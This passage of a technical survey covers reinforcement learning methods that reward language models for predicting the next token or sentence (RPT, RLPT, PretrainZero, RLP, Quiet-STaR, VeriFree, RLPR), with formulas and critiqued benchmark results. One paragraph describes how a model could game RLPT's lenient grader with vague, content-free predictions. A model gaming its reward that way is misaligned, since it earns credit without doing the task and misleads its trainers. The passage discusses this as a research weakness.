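Aggarwal and colleagues also compared kinds of training data and got their best results without multiple-choice questions. Training on questions that required a full expression improved scores on multiple-choice tests as well. These results are a good reason to prefer written answers where a program or a strong grading model can check them. They are a weaker objection to Golden Goose, whose sources include proofs and long explanations with no final expression to compare.

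### Turning preferences into a choice

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies multiple choice to requests that have no correct answer, such as creative writing. It uses existing datasets in which each prompt has a preferred response and a rejected one. The model in training receives both in random order and earns a reward for picking the preferred one.

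Training on these choices alone made the model's responses very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training in which the model wrote responses and a reward model scored them.

They tested the combination on seven benchmarks for conversation, creative writing and instruction following. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 40.76, compared with 37.47 after training with the reward model alone. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning, the difference was only 0.5 points. The DeepSeek model averaged 33.77 after direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from preference pairs without asking the model to choose between them. This suggests that reasoning about the choice helped beyond the preference data itself, although that run did not include the added training with a reward model.

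The answer key in this method shows only which response was labeled as preferred in the dataset. A gap question about a story would have a similar limitation. GPT-5 could remove a sentence and write eight alternatives, but it could not make them wrong in the way an unbalanced equation is wrong. A skilled reader might even prefer one of the alternatives, but the model being trained would still be rewarded only for choosing the author's sentence.

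## Rewarding correct prediction of the next token or sentence

Golden Goose needs a strong model to choose the gap and write the distractors. If the trainer simply stops a text partway and asks what comes next, the text supplies both the question and the answer key. Ordinary pre-training already uses text this way. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

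where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the author wrote. If the model gives "size" a probability of 0.2 after "Electric force grows with charge", that position contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.4 improves the contribution to −0.92. The model gets credit for coming closer, and one pass through a text covers every position in it.

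In standard next-token pretraining, the model cannot write any reasoning before it predicts. It does the same amount of computation for a token that completes a stock phrase as for one that completes a calculation. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, has the model reason before it predicts. It applies GRPO to eight rollouts for each position, so a correct prediction also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

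Each prediction therefore uses a great deal of compute. The main run used at least two million rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each to practise predicting about 256,000 tokens (1,000 steps of 256 positions). A large pre-training run typically covers more than 256,000 tokens in a single update.

### Matching the start of the real text

The verifier needs a rule for comparing the model's prediction with the text, because the model may write several tokens or divide a word differently from the tokeniser. Dong and colleagues compare bytes, the units in which a computer stores text (one per character in plain English). Their prefix-matching reward is

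$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar{y} = \bar{x}_{\ge t}[1:l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *ȳ* is the prediction in bytes, *l* is its length, and *x̄*₍≥ₜ₎[1:*l*] is the first *l* bytes of the real continuation. 𝓛 is the set of lengths at which a token of the real text ends.

The sentence about electric force continues " size and decreases with distance squared". If the tokens are " size" (5 bytes with its space), " and" (4) and " decreases" (10), then 𝓛 starts with 5, 9 and 19:

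| Prediction | Bytes | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| " size" | 5 | 1 | Matches the text and ends with a token |
| " size and" | 9 | 1 | Matches the text and ends with a token |
| " size an" | 8 | 0 | Matches the text but stops inside a token |
| "size" | 4 | 0 | Lacks the opening space |
| " strength" | 9 | 0 | Differs from the text |

A longer prediction gets no more reward than a shorter one, and it can be right only if its first token is right, so the reward doesn't favor predicting more than one token. Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token, and giving each wrong token a partial reward equal to the probability the model assigned it. These versions performed about as well as prefix matching.

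### Picking the uncertain tokens

Many tokens are too easy to be effective examples, so Dong and colleagues filter them out before training. A small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the text and computes the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens at each position:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.13 when one token has a probability of 0.97 and another has 0.03, and about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. The trainer discards positions whose entropy is below a threshold and trains on the rest.

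The filter can detect uncertainty but not its source. In one of the paper's examples, the text breaks off after "Scale the small circle by a factor of", and a reader could work out the number from the geometry. In another, it breaks off after "we can go over some". The model's candidates, "examples", "steps" and "methods", would all make sense, and reasoning cannot establish which one the author chose. Both positions could pass the filter.

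Reasoning about the next token can also cause errors that don't arise when a model reasons about the problem itself. In the circle example, the model arrives at 30/13 as a likely continuation, then concludes the next token must be a space and writes the word "space" repeatedly.

Dong and colleagues present RPT as a way to use web text for reinforcement learning, but they trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens in a worked solution follow from earlier ones, which makes them useful to train on. A news article probably contains far fewer such tokens. The researchers also started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already write long chains of thought.

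### Accuracy on uncertain tokens

The team tested the trained model on 200 OmniMATH samples that it had not seen. They called a position easy if its entropy was above 0.5, medium if it was above 1.0, and hard if it was above 1.5, so even the easy positions involved some doubt. The table shows how often each model predicted the right token, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
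| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| RPT-14B, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Before training, reasoning made the model far worse at prediction, and much of the problem seems to have been that the task was unfamiliar. The untrained model's success rate ranged from 3% to 6% across seven wordings of the prompt. Even with the best wording, at least one of eight attempts succeeded at only 19% of positions, so most positions could not have been effective training examples at first.

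The rise from 1.41% to 23.75% on hard tokens therefore partly reflects the model learning what the task requires. The gain over direct prediction, from 20.43% to 23.75%, is a better measure of what reasoning adds. The model's average accuracy also matched that of a direct predictor with 32 billion parameters. But the direct predictors had no extra training on OmniMATH, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with the style of competition solutions.

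Dong and colleagues also report that accuracy rises predictably with training compute *C*, following the curve

$$P(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + P^*$$

where *P*\* is the accuracy that the curve approaches as compute grows. They fitted the curve's three parameters to measurements at six points in training. With so few points, a close fit is weak evidence about what would happen in a much longer run.

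### From predicting tokens to answering questions

Better token prediction matters here only if it helps with other work. Dong and colleagues gave three models ordinary RLVR on 256 questions with checkable answers and tested them on another 200:

| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| With ordinary next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7 | 13.0 |
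| RPT-14B | 56.3 | 58.3 |

After RLVR, RPT was 5.6 points ahead of the original model. It had already led by 5.1 points before RLVR, so its lead grew by only 0.5 points during that training.

With one answer to each of 200 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The team evidently averaged several answers per question, because a single pass could only give multiples of 0.5%. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual answers, and using the same questions for every model makes the comparison more precise. But the choice of questions still adds error, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

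The drop to 10.7% is weak evidence about the value of ordinary training in general. OmniMATH's solutions are polished text without long chains of thought, so training a reasoning model to imitate them could easily disrupt how it reasons.

On broader multiple-choice exams, RPT raised scores from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines. The MMLU-Pro gains extended beyond mathematics, with scores rising in 12 of the 14 subjects. Business rose the most (6.5 points), while economics fell by 3 points.

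The paper also claims gains of 7 and about 22 points over the 32-billion-parameter model, but its table gives 1.8 and 14.6 points. The claimed gains instead match the gap to the 14-billion-parameter model. In both comparisons the other model answered without reasoning, so neither isolates the effect of RPT.

As further evidence that RPT teaches a distinctive way of thinking, Dong and colleagues report that its chains of thought use "hypothesis" patterns 161.8% more than the original model's do when solving problems. They measured this pattern by counting the keywords "probably" and "something like". A model guessing the next word will naturally write "probably" more often than one solving an equation, so the difference in tasks could explain the increase.

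### Predicting a sentence from one side or both

A single token often carries very little of an argument, so *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model predict a whole sentence instead. The method, developed at the Chinese company Tencent and called RLPT, uses two forms of next-segment reasoning.

A program divides a text into sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and drops those that are too short. In next-sentence prediction, the model receives all the text before *s*ᵢ and predicts *s*ᵢ. In middle-sentence prediction, it also receives the next sentence, *s*ᵢ₊₁. This is like filling in a missing step in a solution when the following step is given.

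In one of the paper's examples, a solution splits an integral into two parts. The first part equals 2 sin(*a*ξ)/ξ and the second equals zero. The model reasons that the author will now combine them, and predicts a sentence that gives 2 sin(*a*ξ)/ξ as the final answer. If the trainer instead hid the sentence about the second part and showed this conclusion, the model could infer that the second part must be zero.

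RLPT trains on both exercises together and maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{next}}[r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{middle}}[r]$$

where 𝔼[*r*] is the average reward for each exercise and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second. If the model gets 30% of next sentences and 40% of middle sentences right, and λ is 0.5, the objective is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Li and colleagues used a much wider range of text than Dong and colleagues, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations. For mathematical reasoning, they added high-quality questions and answers, so their mathematics results do not come from plain text alone.

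### From the same words to the same meaning

Prefix matching on bytes would hardly ever reward a whole sentence. If a model had an 80% chance of matching each of the author's words, it would reproduce a 15-word sentence only 3.5% of the time. "The transform is therefore 2 sin(*a*ξ)/ξ" and "Combining the two parts gives 2 sin(*a*ξ)/ξ" state the same mathematical result, but they would fail a byte comparison.

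Li and colleagues therefore use a second language model as a grader. Their first version gave a reward only when the prediction and the hidden sentence had exactly the same meaning. This was still too strict, because sentences contain different amounts of information: one might hold a single formula and another the whole solution to a subproblem. The model often predicted the hidden sentence correctly but got no reward because it continued with the content of the next one.

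In the final version, the grader is given several sentences of the real text and checks whether the prediction matches the meaning of their opening part. This resembles Dong and colleagues' prefix rule but compares meaning instead of bytes. The change made training more stable, lengthened responses and improved results on mathematics.

As with free-text answers to document questions, a grader adds computation (here 4,096 judgements per update) and makes mistakes. If it overlooks a missing ξ in the denominator, it rewards a wrong formula that a byte comparison would reject.

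A model can also learn to exploit the grader, because the grading instructions set no minimum length or amount of content for a prediction. After the two integrals, for example, a model could predict "We now combine these results." A lenient grader might accept this as the start of almost any conclusion and give it the same reward as a prediction that stated the formula. RPT's verifier also rewards short predictions, but it requires the exact next token.

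### RLPT's gains on Qwen3-4B

A base model, one that has only had pre-training, may not follow the instruction to predict a sentence. Li and colleagues begin with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses. This alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 30.6% to 77.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so the fair baseline for RLPT is the model after its cold start:

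| Benchmark | After cold start | After RLPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 | 5.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3 | 39.4 | 8.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 32.3 | 34.3 | 2.0 |
| KOR-Bench | 50.7 | 56.7 | 6.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.7 | 52.7 | 1.0 |

The largest gain, 8.1 points on GPQA Diamond, is also one of the least certain, because the test has only 198 questions and the gain amounts to 16 more correct answers. RLPT raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on the same test from 16.7% to 28.3%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. That model probably learned the required answer format more than it learned science, since its MMLU score stayed at 59.4%.

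The comparison is also weak because it includes no model given supervised training on the same text. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports that a well-designed supervised mix beats this kind of reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether RLPT helps a model that goes on to ordinary RLVR in mathematics. The scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem:

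| Training after the cold start | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| RLPT | 87.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| RLVR | 89.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| RLPT, then RLVR | 90.6 | 29.9 | 29.0 |

On the two AIME competitions, RLPT alone did almost as well as RLVR alone, which is impressive for a method that does not need a checkable final answer. But the model seems to learn much of the same thing from both. RLPT added 6.6 and 5.3 points straight after the cold start, but only 2.3 and 1.3 points when RLVR followed. Each smaller gain is less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the competition. The model trained with both also had more reinforcement learning than the one trained with RLVR alone.

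Li and colleagues also measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Adding RLPT before RLVR raised this from 49.8% to 53.5% on AIME 2024 and from 41.6% to 43.6% on AIME 2025, but lowered it slightly on AMC 2023.

### Letting the model choose what to hide

RPT and RLPT filter out easy tokens and short sentences, but they don't otherwise assess whether a particular piece of text is worth predicting. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of what to predict matters a great deal on ordinary text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict single tokens from Wikipedia, picking the tokens either at random or from the 20% with the highest entropy. Training worked with random tokens but collapsed with high-entropy ones, as each group of rollouts became either entirely right or entirely wrong.

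Their explanation is that an uncertain token in a competition solution is often a hard but learnable step, while an uncertain token in Wikipedia may just be unpredictable. A name in a list or a typing error, for example, would easily pass the entropy filter. The experiment shows that this filter is not a safe default for general text. It does not show that RPT itself would collapse on Wikipedia, because Dong and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason.

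PretrainZero replaces the filter with a choice that the model learns to make. The same model plays two parts:

1. As the chooser, it reads a Wikipedia paragraph, reasons about it, and picks a word or short phrase to hide.
2. As the predictor, it reads the paragraph with the gap, reasons again, and tries to recover the exact words.

The predictor receives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The chooser receives 1 minus the predictor's success rate, which is higher for harder gaps. If the predictor never succeeds, however, the chooser receives 0, which discourages it from hiding something unpredictable.

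With eight attempts per gap, the chooser earns 0.5 if four succeed and 0.875 if only one does, so it earns most for gaps the predictor can barely fill. This keeps the exercise challenging as the model improves, but it can reward a poor gap that the predictor filled once by luck.

The table compares this method with hiding random phrases. "Mathematics" is an average over six benchmarks, and both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 2,000 steps:

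| Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.94 | 26.32 | 42.53 |
| Random phrases | 55.21 | 29.10 | 47.87 |
| PretrainZero | 60.37 | 32.28 | 53.13 |

Random gaps produced between a third and a half of each gain, and the chooser produced the rest. Since the starting model had no special training in reasoning, some of the improvement probably comes from practice at reasoning before answering, whatever the text. In a separate comparison, training on Wikipedia gave better MMLU-Pro results than training on a collection of mathematical documents. This is the best evidence from the three methods that prediction rewards can work outside mathematical text.

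After 400 steps of ordinary RLVR, the PretrainZero model's advantage over a model that had skipped PretrainZero shrank to 2.35 points on MMLU-Pro, 3.04 on SuperGPQA and 2.81 in mathematics. RLPT's advantage shrank in the same way.

### One author's continuation among many

In all three methods, a match with the original text is good evidence of understanding when the earlier text leaves only one reasonable continuation, as it does near the end of a calculation. When several continuations are reasonable, a sensible prediction can get no reward, for example if the model predicts "magnitude" where the original says "size".

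Even the mathematical examples contain such choices. After the two integrals, the author could have discussed what happens when ξ is zero before giving the final formula. The model considers this possibility in its chain of thought and rejects it as less usual. If the author had done this, the model's formula would probably have earned 0 despite being correct. A grader can accept different wording but not a different next step, because it compares the prediction only with the text.

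Exact-match rewards also favour the most common continuation. Suppose that, after "we can go over some", authors write "examples" 50% of the time, "steps" 30% and "methods" 20%. If a model predicts each word *y* with probability π(*y*) and authors use it with probability *q*(*y*), its expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,q(y)$$

A model that copies the authors' proportions earns an average reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while one that always answers "examples" earns 0.5. Ordinary next-token training instead favours matching the real proportions, because its logarithmic loss heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to "steps" or "methods". *RLP* (2025) brings probabilities back into the reward by scoring a chain of thought on how much it raises the probability of the author's token.

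This preference applies to the model's answers in the prediction exercise, and it may not carry over to free writing. If it did, it would be a drawback for fiction, where the most predictable next sentence is often dull. Dong, Li, Xing and their colleagues tested their models on exams, mathematics and logic, so their results don't show whether it carries over.

More context can narrow the range of valid continuations. In RLPT's middle-sentence exercise, the sentence after the gap rules out many alternatives. In PretrainZero, the model that chooses what to mask is given the whole paragraph and prompted to pick a gap whose answer is short and as close to unique as possible. Even so, one of the paper's examples is a sentence about a racehorse that won "seventeen additional [mask] events". The answer is "stakes", but "championship", another of the model's candidates, would also fit the grammar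 and subject.

Under the same prompt, the chooser must hide one or more entities, such as names. This makes an exact match a fairer test, but it also steers training away from sentences in which an author argues, judges or tells a story, as K2V's fill-in-the-blank questions do.

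## Rewarding thoughts that make the real text more probable

Exact matching ignores part of what a thought achieves. Suppose a model gives "size" a probability of 0.2 after "Electric force grows with charge", and 0.5 once it has reasoned about the physics. The thought helped, but half of the predictions that follow it will still earn nothing. *RLP*, a method that researchers at Nvidia published in October 2025, rewards the improvement itself:

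$$r(c) = \ln P_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \ln P_{\text{copy}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model gives to the real next token *x*ₜ after writing the thought *c*. The second is the log-probability that a slightly older copy of the model gives to the same token, given the same text without a thought. In the example, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. A thought that lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 would get a reward of ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

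The trainer reads off the probability directly, so the model doesn't have to produce the token. The table compares this reward with exact matching on three tokens:

| Probability without the thought | Probability with it | RLP reward | Mixed groups of 8 under exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 8% |

The graded reward can rank the thoughts even for a token that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so the RLP team picks tokens at random, without an entropy filter. But the logarithm gives hard tokens a lot of weight. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns more than twice as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, although at 0.01 the model would still be wrong 99% of the time.

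### One step of training

1. The trainer draws 512 texts and picks one random position in each.
2. The model reads the text before that position and writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens.
3. For each thought, the model gives a probability to the real next token. The older copy gives its own probability without a thought.
4. The trainer computes the 16 rewards and compares each with their mean.
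5. The optimiser makes the tokens of better-than-average thoughts more probable and those of worse ones less probable. It applies no update to the real token, so the model isn't directly practising the text.
6. The older copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the model's new parameters.

With *G* thoughts per position, the advantage in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where *r̄* is the mean reward. The factor *G*/(*G* − 1) corrects for the fact that each thought's own reward is part of the mean.

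The RLP paper gives two reasons for letting the copy lag: the two terms of the reward would become almost equal if it kept up exactly, and the comparison would get easier as the model improved if it never moved. The copy moves 0.1% of the way toward the current model at each step, so the starting model still makes up about 82% of it after 200 steps.

By the published formula, however, comparing against the copy shows whether thinking helps but has no effect on what the model learns. The copy's probability determines the second term, which is the same for all 16 thoughts at a position, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean. If four thoughts give the real token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their advantages are the same whether the copy's probability was 0.05 or 0.9. A test of four update speeds for the copy is consistent with this, with average scores between 38.8% and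 39.5%.

Because only the comparison between thoughts matters, training can reinforce a harmful thought. In an example from the paper's appendix, four thoughts receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all of them make the real token less probable. The last is the least harmful, so it gets an advantage of +0.33. This is still progress, as explained there, because moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the expected reward (from −0.55 to −0.53 after one step). But it doesn't guarantee that the model will ever predict better with thoughts than without them.

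### What the reward measures on average

A single reward depends on which token the author happened to write. The paper proves what a thought earns on average over all the tokens that could have come next. The result uses cross-entropy, which measures how much a predictor *q* is surprised, on average, by tokens that occur with probabilities *p*:

$$\text{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

If *p*\* is the distribution of real text at a position, then for any fixed thought

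$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p^*}[r(c)] = \text{CE}(p^*, P_{\text{copy}}) - \text{CE}(p^*, P_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid c))$$

The expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so the more a thought improves the model's predictions of real text, the higher its reward on average.

Suppose again that authors continue the text "we can go over some" with "examples" 50% of the time, "steps" 30% and "methods" 20%. A model that assigns equal probability to all three has a cross-entropy of 1.10. A thought that moves the model to the true proportions lowers this to 1.03, for an average reward of 0.07. A thought that makes it assign 98% to "examples" and 1% to each alternative raises the cross-entropy to 2.31, for an average reward of −1.21. Unlike exact matching, the logarithmic reward is highest on average when the model's probabilities match the true proportions.

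The proof covers one position and one thought at a time. It doesn't show that training will find good thoughts, or that better prediction will make the model better at answering questions.

### Results on a small model

The RLP team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. A second copy had ordinary continued pre-training on the same tokens. All versions then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR on mathematics problems. The scores are averages over eight mathematics and science benchmarks:

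| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| With continued pre-training | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| With RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

The mathematics part of these averages mistakenly divides the sum of five scores by six. Correcting this raises every figure by about 2 points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

RLP's lead over continued pre-training fell by half after post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6, although the paper describes the gains as compounding. The lead came almost entirely from science. In mathematics, continued pre-training did nearly as well, scoring 57.5% on MATH-500 against RLP's 58.5%. On MMLU, RLP raised the score from 50.1% to 56.1%, while continued pre-training lowered it to 42.0%.

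Generating 16 long thoughts takes much more computation than reading one passage, so the team also compared RLP with continued pre-training at matched computation. RLP trained on 170 million tokens from Akter and colleagues' question set, and continued pre-training used 6 billion tokens, about 35 times as many. RLP averaged 43.4% and continued pre-training 38.0%, compared with 34.2% for the untrained model. (The appendix gives 35.6% for the 6-billion-token baseline, but that figure belongs to a different run.) The comparison favors the baseline because it counts generating a token and training on one as equal computation, although training takes about three times as much arithmetic.

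Another comparison gives more direct evidence about the change from right-or-wrong rewards to graded ones. The team trained the same small model with Dong and colleagues' prefix-matching method. With the same number of rewarded tokens, the model scored 46.0% in mathematics and 38.8% in science after RLP, and 36.7% and 34.4% after prefix matching. A small base model should guess right less often than the reasoning model Dong and colleagues used, so it should learn less from a right-or-wrong reward.

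### The text hardly matters

The team repeated the 170-million-token run on other kinds of text:

| Text used for RLP | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 34.2 |
| OmniMATH (competition problems) | 58.0 | 41.4 |
| Akter and colleagues' questions | 62.7 | 43.4 |
| Academic papers | 59.8 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Web pages | 61.6 | 42.1 |

The paper presents this as evidence that RLP can draw a reasoning signal from any text. Another reading is that the text contributes little and most of the gain comes from practice at thinking before answering. Web pages improved the competition mathematics score more than competition problems did, which is hard to explain if the model was mainly learning from the content. (The paper describes the web pages in one place as question-and-answer pairs, so they may be less ordinary than their label suggests.)

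The length of the thoughts, by contrast, made a large difference. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the trained model averaged 42.2%. With a cap of 64, it averaged 11.5%, far below the untrained model, and its score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 54.2% to 2.8%. The run was too short for the model to have lost that much arithmetic ability, so much of the difference must come from how it writes out its answers.

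### The jump on the 12-billion-parameter model

RLP's most striking result is on Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, where the overall average was 61.32% with RLP and 42.81% without it. The RLP version had seen 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training before it received 250 million tokens of RLP, while the baseline had continued ordinary pre-training to 20 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Base | RLP | Base, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
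|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 72.3 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| AMC23 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Minerva | 22.6 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| MMLU | 54.1 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.2 | 53.1 | 61.8 | 67.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.3 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 48.0 |
| Overall | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The science scores rose sharply, but scores on two of the four mathematics tests fell. The overall gain of 18.5 points counts science twice because it averages one mathematics score with two science scores. Both science scores come from the same three exams, one using the model's most likely answer and the other using sampled answers. If mathematics and science counted equally, the gain would be about 15 points.

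Answer format probably explains a good part of the rest. The base model solved 80% of the problems on MATH-500 but did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. A model that good at math should beat chance unless many of its responses end without a readable choice. This explanation is more likely given that an earlier version of the model, after 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, scored only 11.6% on MMLU and 9.1% on GPQA Diamond. Scores that far below chance usually mean that the grader found no answer to mark.

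Post-training, which among other things teaches a model how to present an answer, removed most of RLP's advantage. It raised the base model's MMLU-Pro score to 61.8%, above the 53.1% RLP had reached before post-training, and cut RLP's overall lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. With sampled answers, the post-trained base model led in science, by 66.9% to 64.8%. RLP kept a 4.8-point lead in mathematics, but much of that comes from AMC23, where the base model's score had unexpectedly dropped during post-training.

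Qwen3-14B-Base is a better test at this size because it could already answer multiple-choice questions, scoring 76.6% on MMLU. RLP raised its overall average from 60.7% to 65.0%. This 4.3-point gain is much closer to the small Qwen model's, and it is a more realistic estimate of what RLP adds to a model that can already answer such questions.

### Thinking after every word

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) rewarded thoughts for making text more probable before RLP did. It trained Mistral 7B to write a short thought after every token of a web page, with learned markers at the start and end of each thought. A small added network set how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought relative to the one made without it, because early in training the thoughts would otherwise have made the model's predictions worse.

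Zelikman and colleagues rewarded a thought by the log-probability of the next few real tokens after it, minus the log of those tokens' average probability across all the thoughts at that position. The older copy of the model cancels out of RLP's advantages, so the two methods rank thoughts in much the same way. However, RLP writes far longer thoughts at a single position and leaves out the ordinary next-token training that Zelikman and colleagues kept.

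In one example, a page about magnesium nitride breaks off after "magnesium nitride can be". The model's thought includes the equation for magnesium reacting with nitrogen, which makes the real continuation, "formed by heating the metal", easier to predict.

Training on technical web pages raised the model's accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The model answered directly in these tests, with no visible chain of thought. Training on a broader sample of the web gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. On average, thoughts hardly improved the prediction of ordinary tokens. They helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

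Thinking after every token is very slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages until it can predict text without writing thoughts, to try to keep the benefit of thinking without the delay.

### Scoring a reference answer

The same idea can replace the grading model for questions with an answer key. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, has the model reason about a question and then rewards it with the probability it gives to the reference answer *y*\*:

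$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where *x* is the question and *z* is the reasoning. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward that a verifier would give. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning, the model would write the right answer 30% of the time. A verifier pays 1 in three cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree removes the luck of which answer the model happened to write.

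VeriFree rewards a chain of thought with the probability it gives the reference answer, while some earlier methods used the logarithm of that probability. One of them, JLB, also trained the model to write the reference answer after every chain of thought, good or bad. The VeriFree paper gives an example in which reasoning about apples ends in 7 but the reference answer is 6. JLB would still train the model to answer 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree weights this training by the reference answer's probability, which is small when the reasoning leads to a different answer.

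On MMLU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.2% when trained with VeriFree and 65.9% when trained with Ma and colleagues' grading model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree therefore removes the need for a grading model with little or no loss of accuracy, at least on short answers. Its training set included only answers of fewer than seven tokens, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

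*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product of the token probabilities with their average, so one awkward synonym can no longer pull the score close to zero. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

The average can also hide a decisive error. Suppose the key is "The reaction is not spontaneous" and each word is one token. Reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion might give "not" a probability of 0.05 and every other word 0.95. The average would still be 0.77. This does less harm than it might seem, because training compares that score with the score for correct reasoning, which would be about 0.95.

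Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, then set negative results to 0. The subtraction alone would cancel out, as it does in RLP, but it has an effect when combined with the floor at 0. If every chain of thought lowers the answer's score, they all get a reward of 0, so the trainer reinforces none of them.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' set, without the mathematics. The table compares the result with other methods on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and on an average of seven benchmarks:

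| Method | Source of the reward | TheoremQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary RLVR | Rules | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| General-Reasoner | Trained grading model | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole answer | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | Average probability per token | 55.4 | 53.6 |

RLPR scored highest, but beat simple rules by only 1 point. When Yu and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer in RLPR instead, its TheoremQA score fell to 33.5%, below the untrained model's. VeriFree, with its short answers, scored higher than that. Its low score in the table may be partly due to the set-up, since Yu and colleagues ran it themselves on a different base model and found it sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

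### The best predictor repeats people's mistakes

With an answer key, making the reference more probable is a reasonable goal as long as the key is right. Ordinary text has no such guarantee, and the theory behind RLP makes the consequence precise. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, q) = H(p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

*H*(*p*\*) is the entropy of the text itself, which no predictor can reduce. *D*(*p*\* ‖ *q*) measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the real ones, and it is zero only when they match exactly. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model reproduces the distribution of human text, including its errors. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that thoughts offer no advantage in principle to a model that already predicts text optimally.

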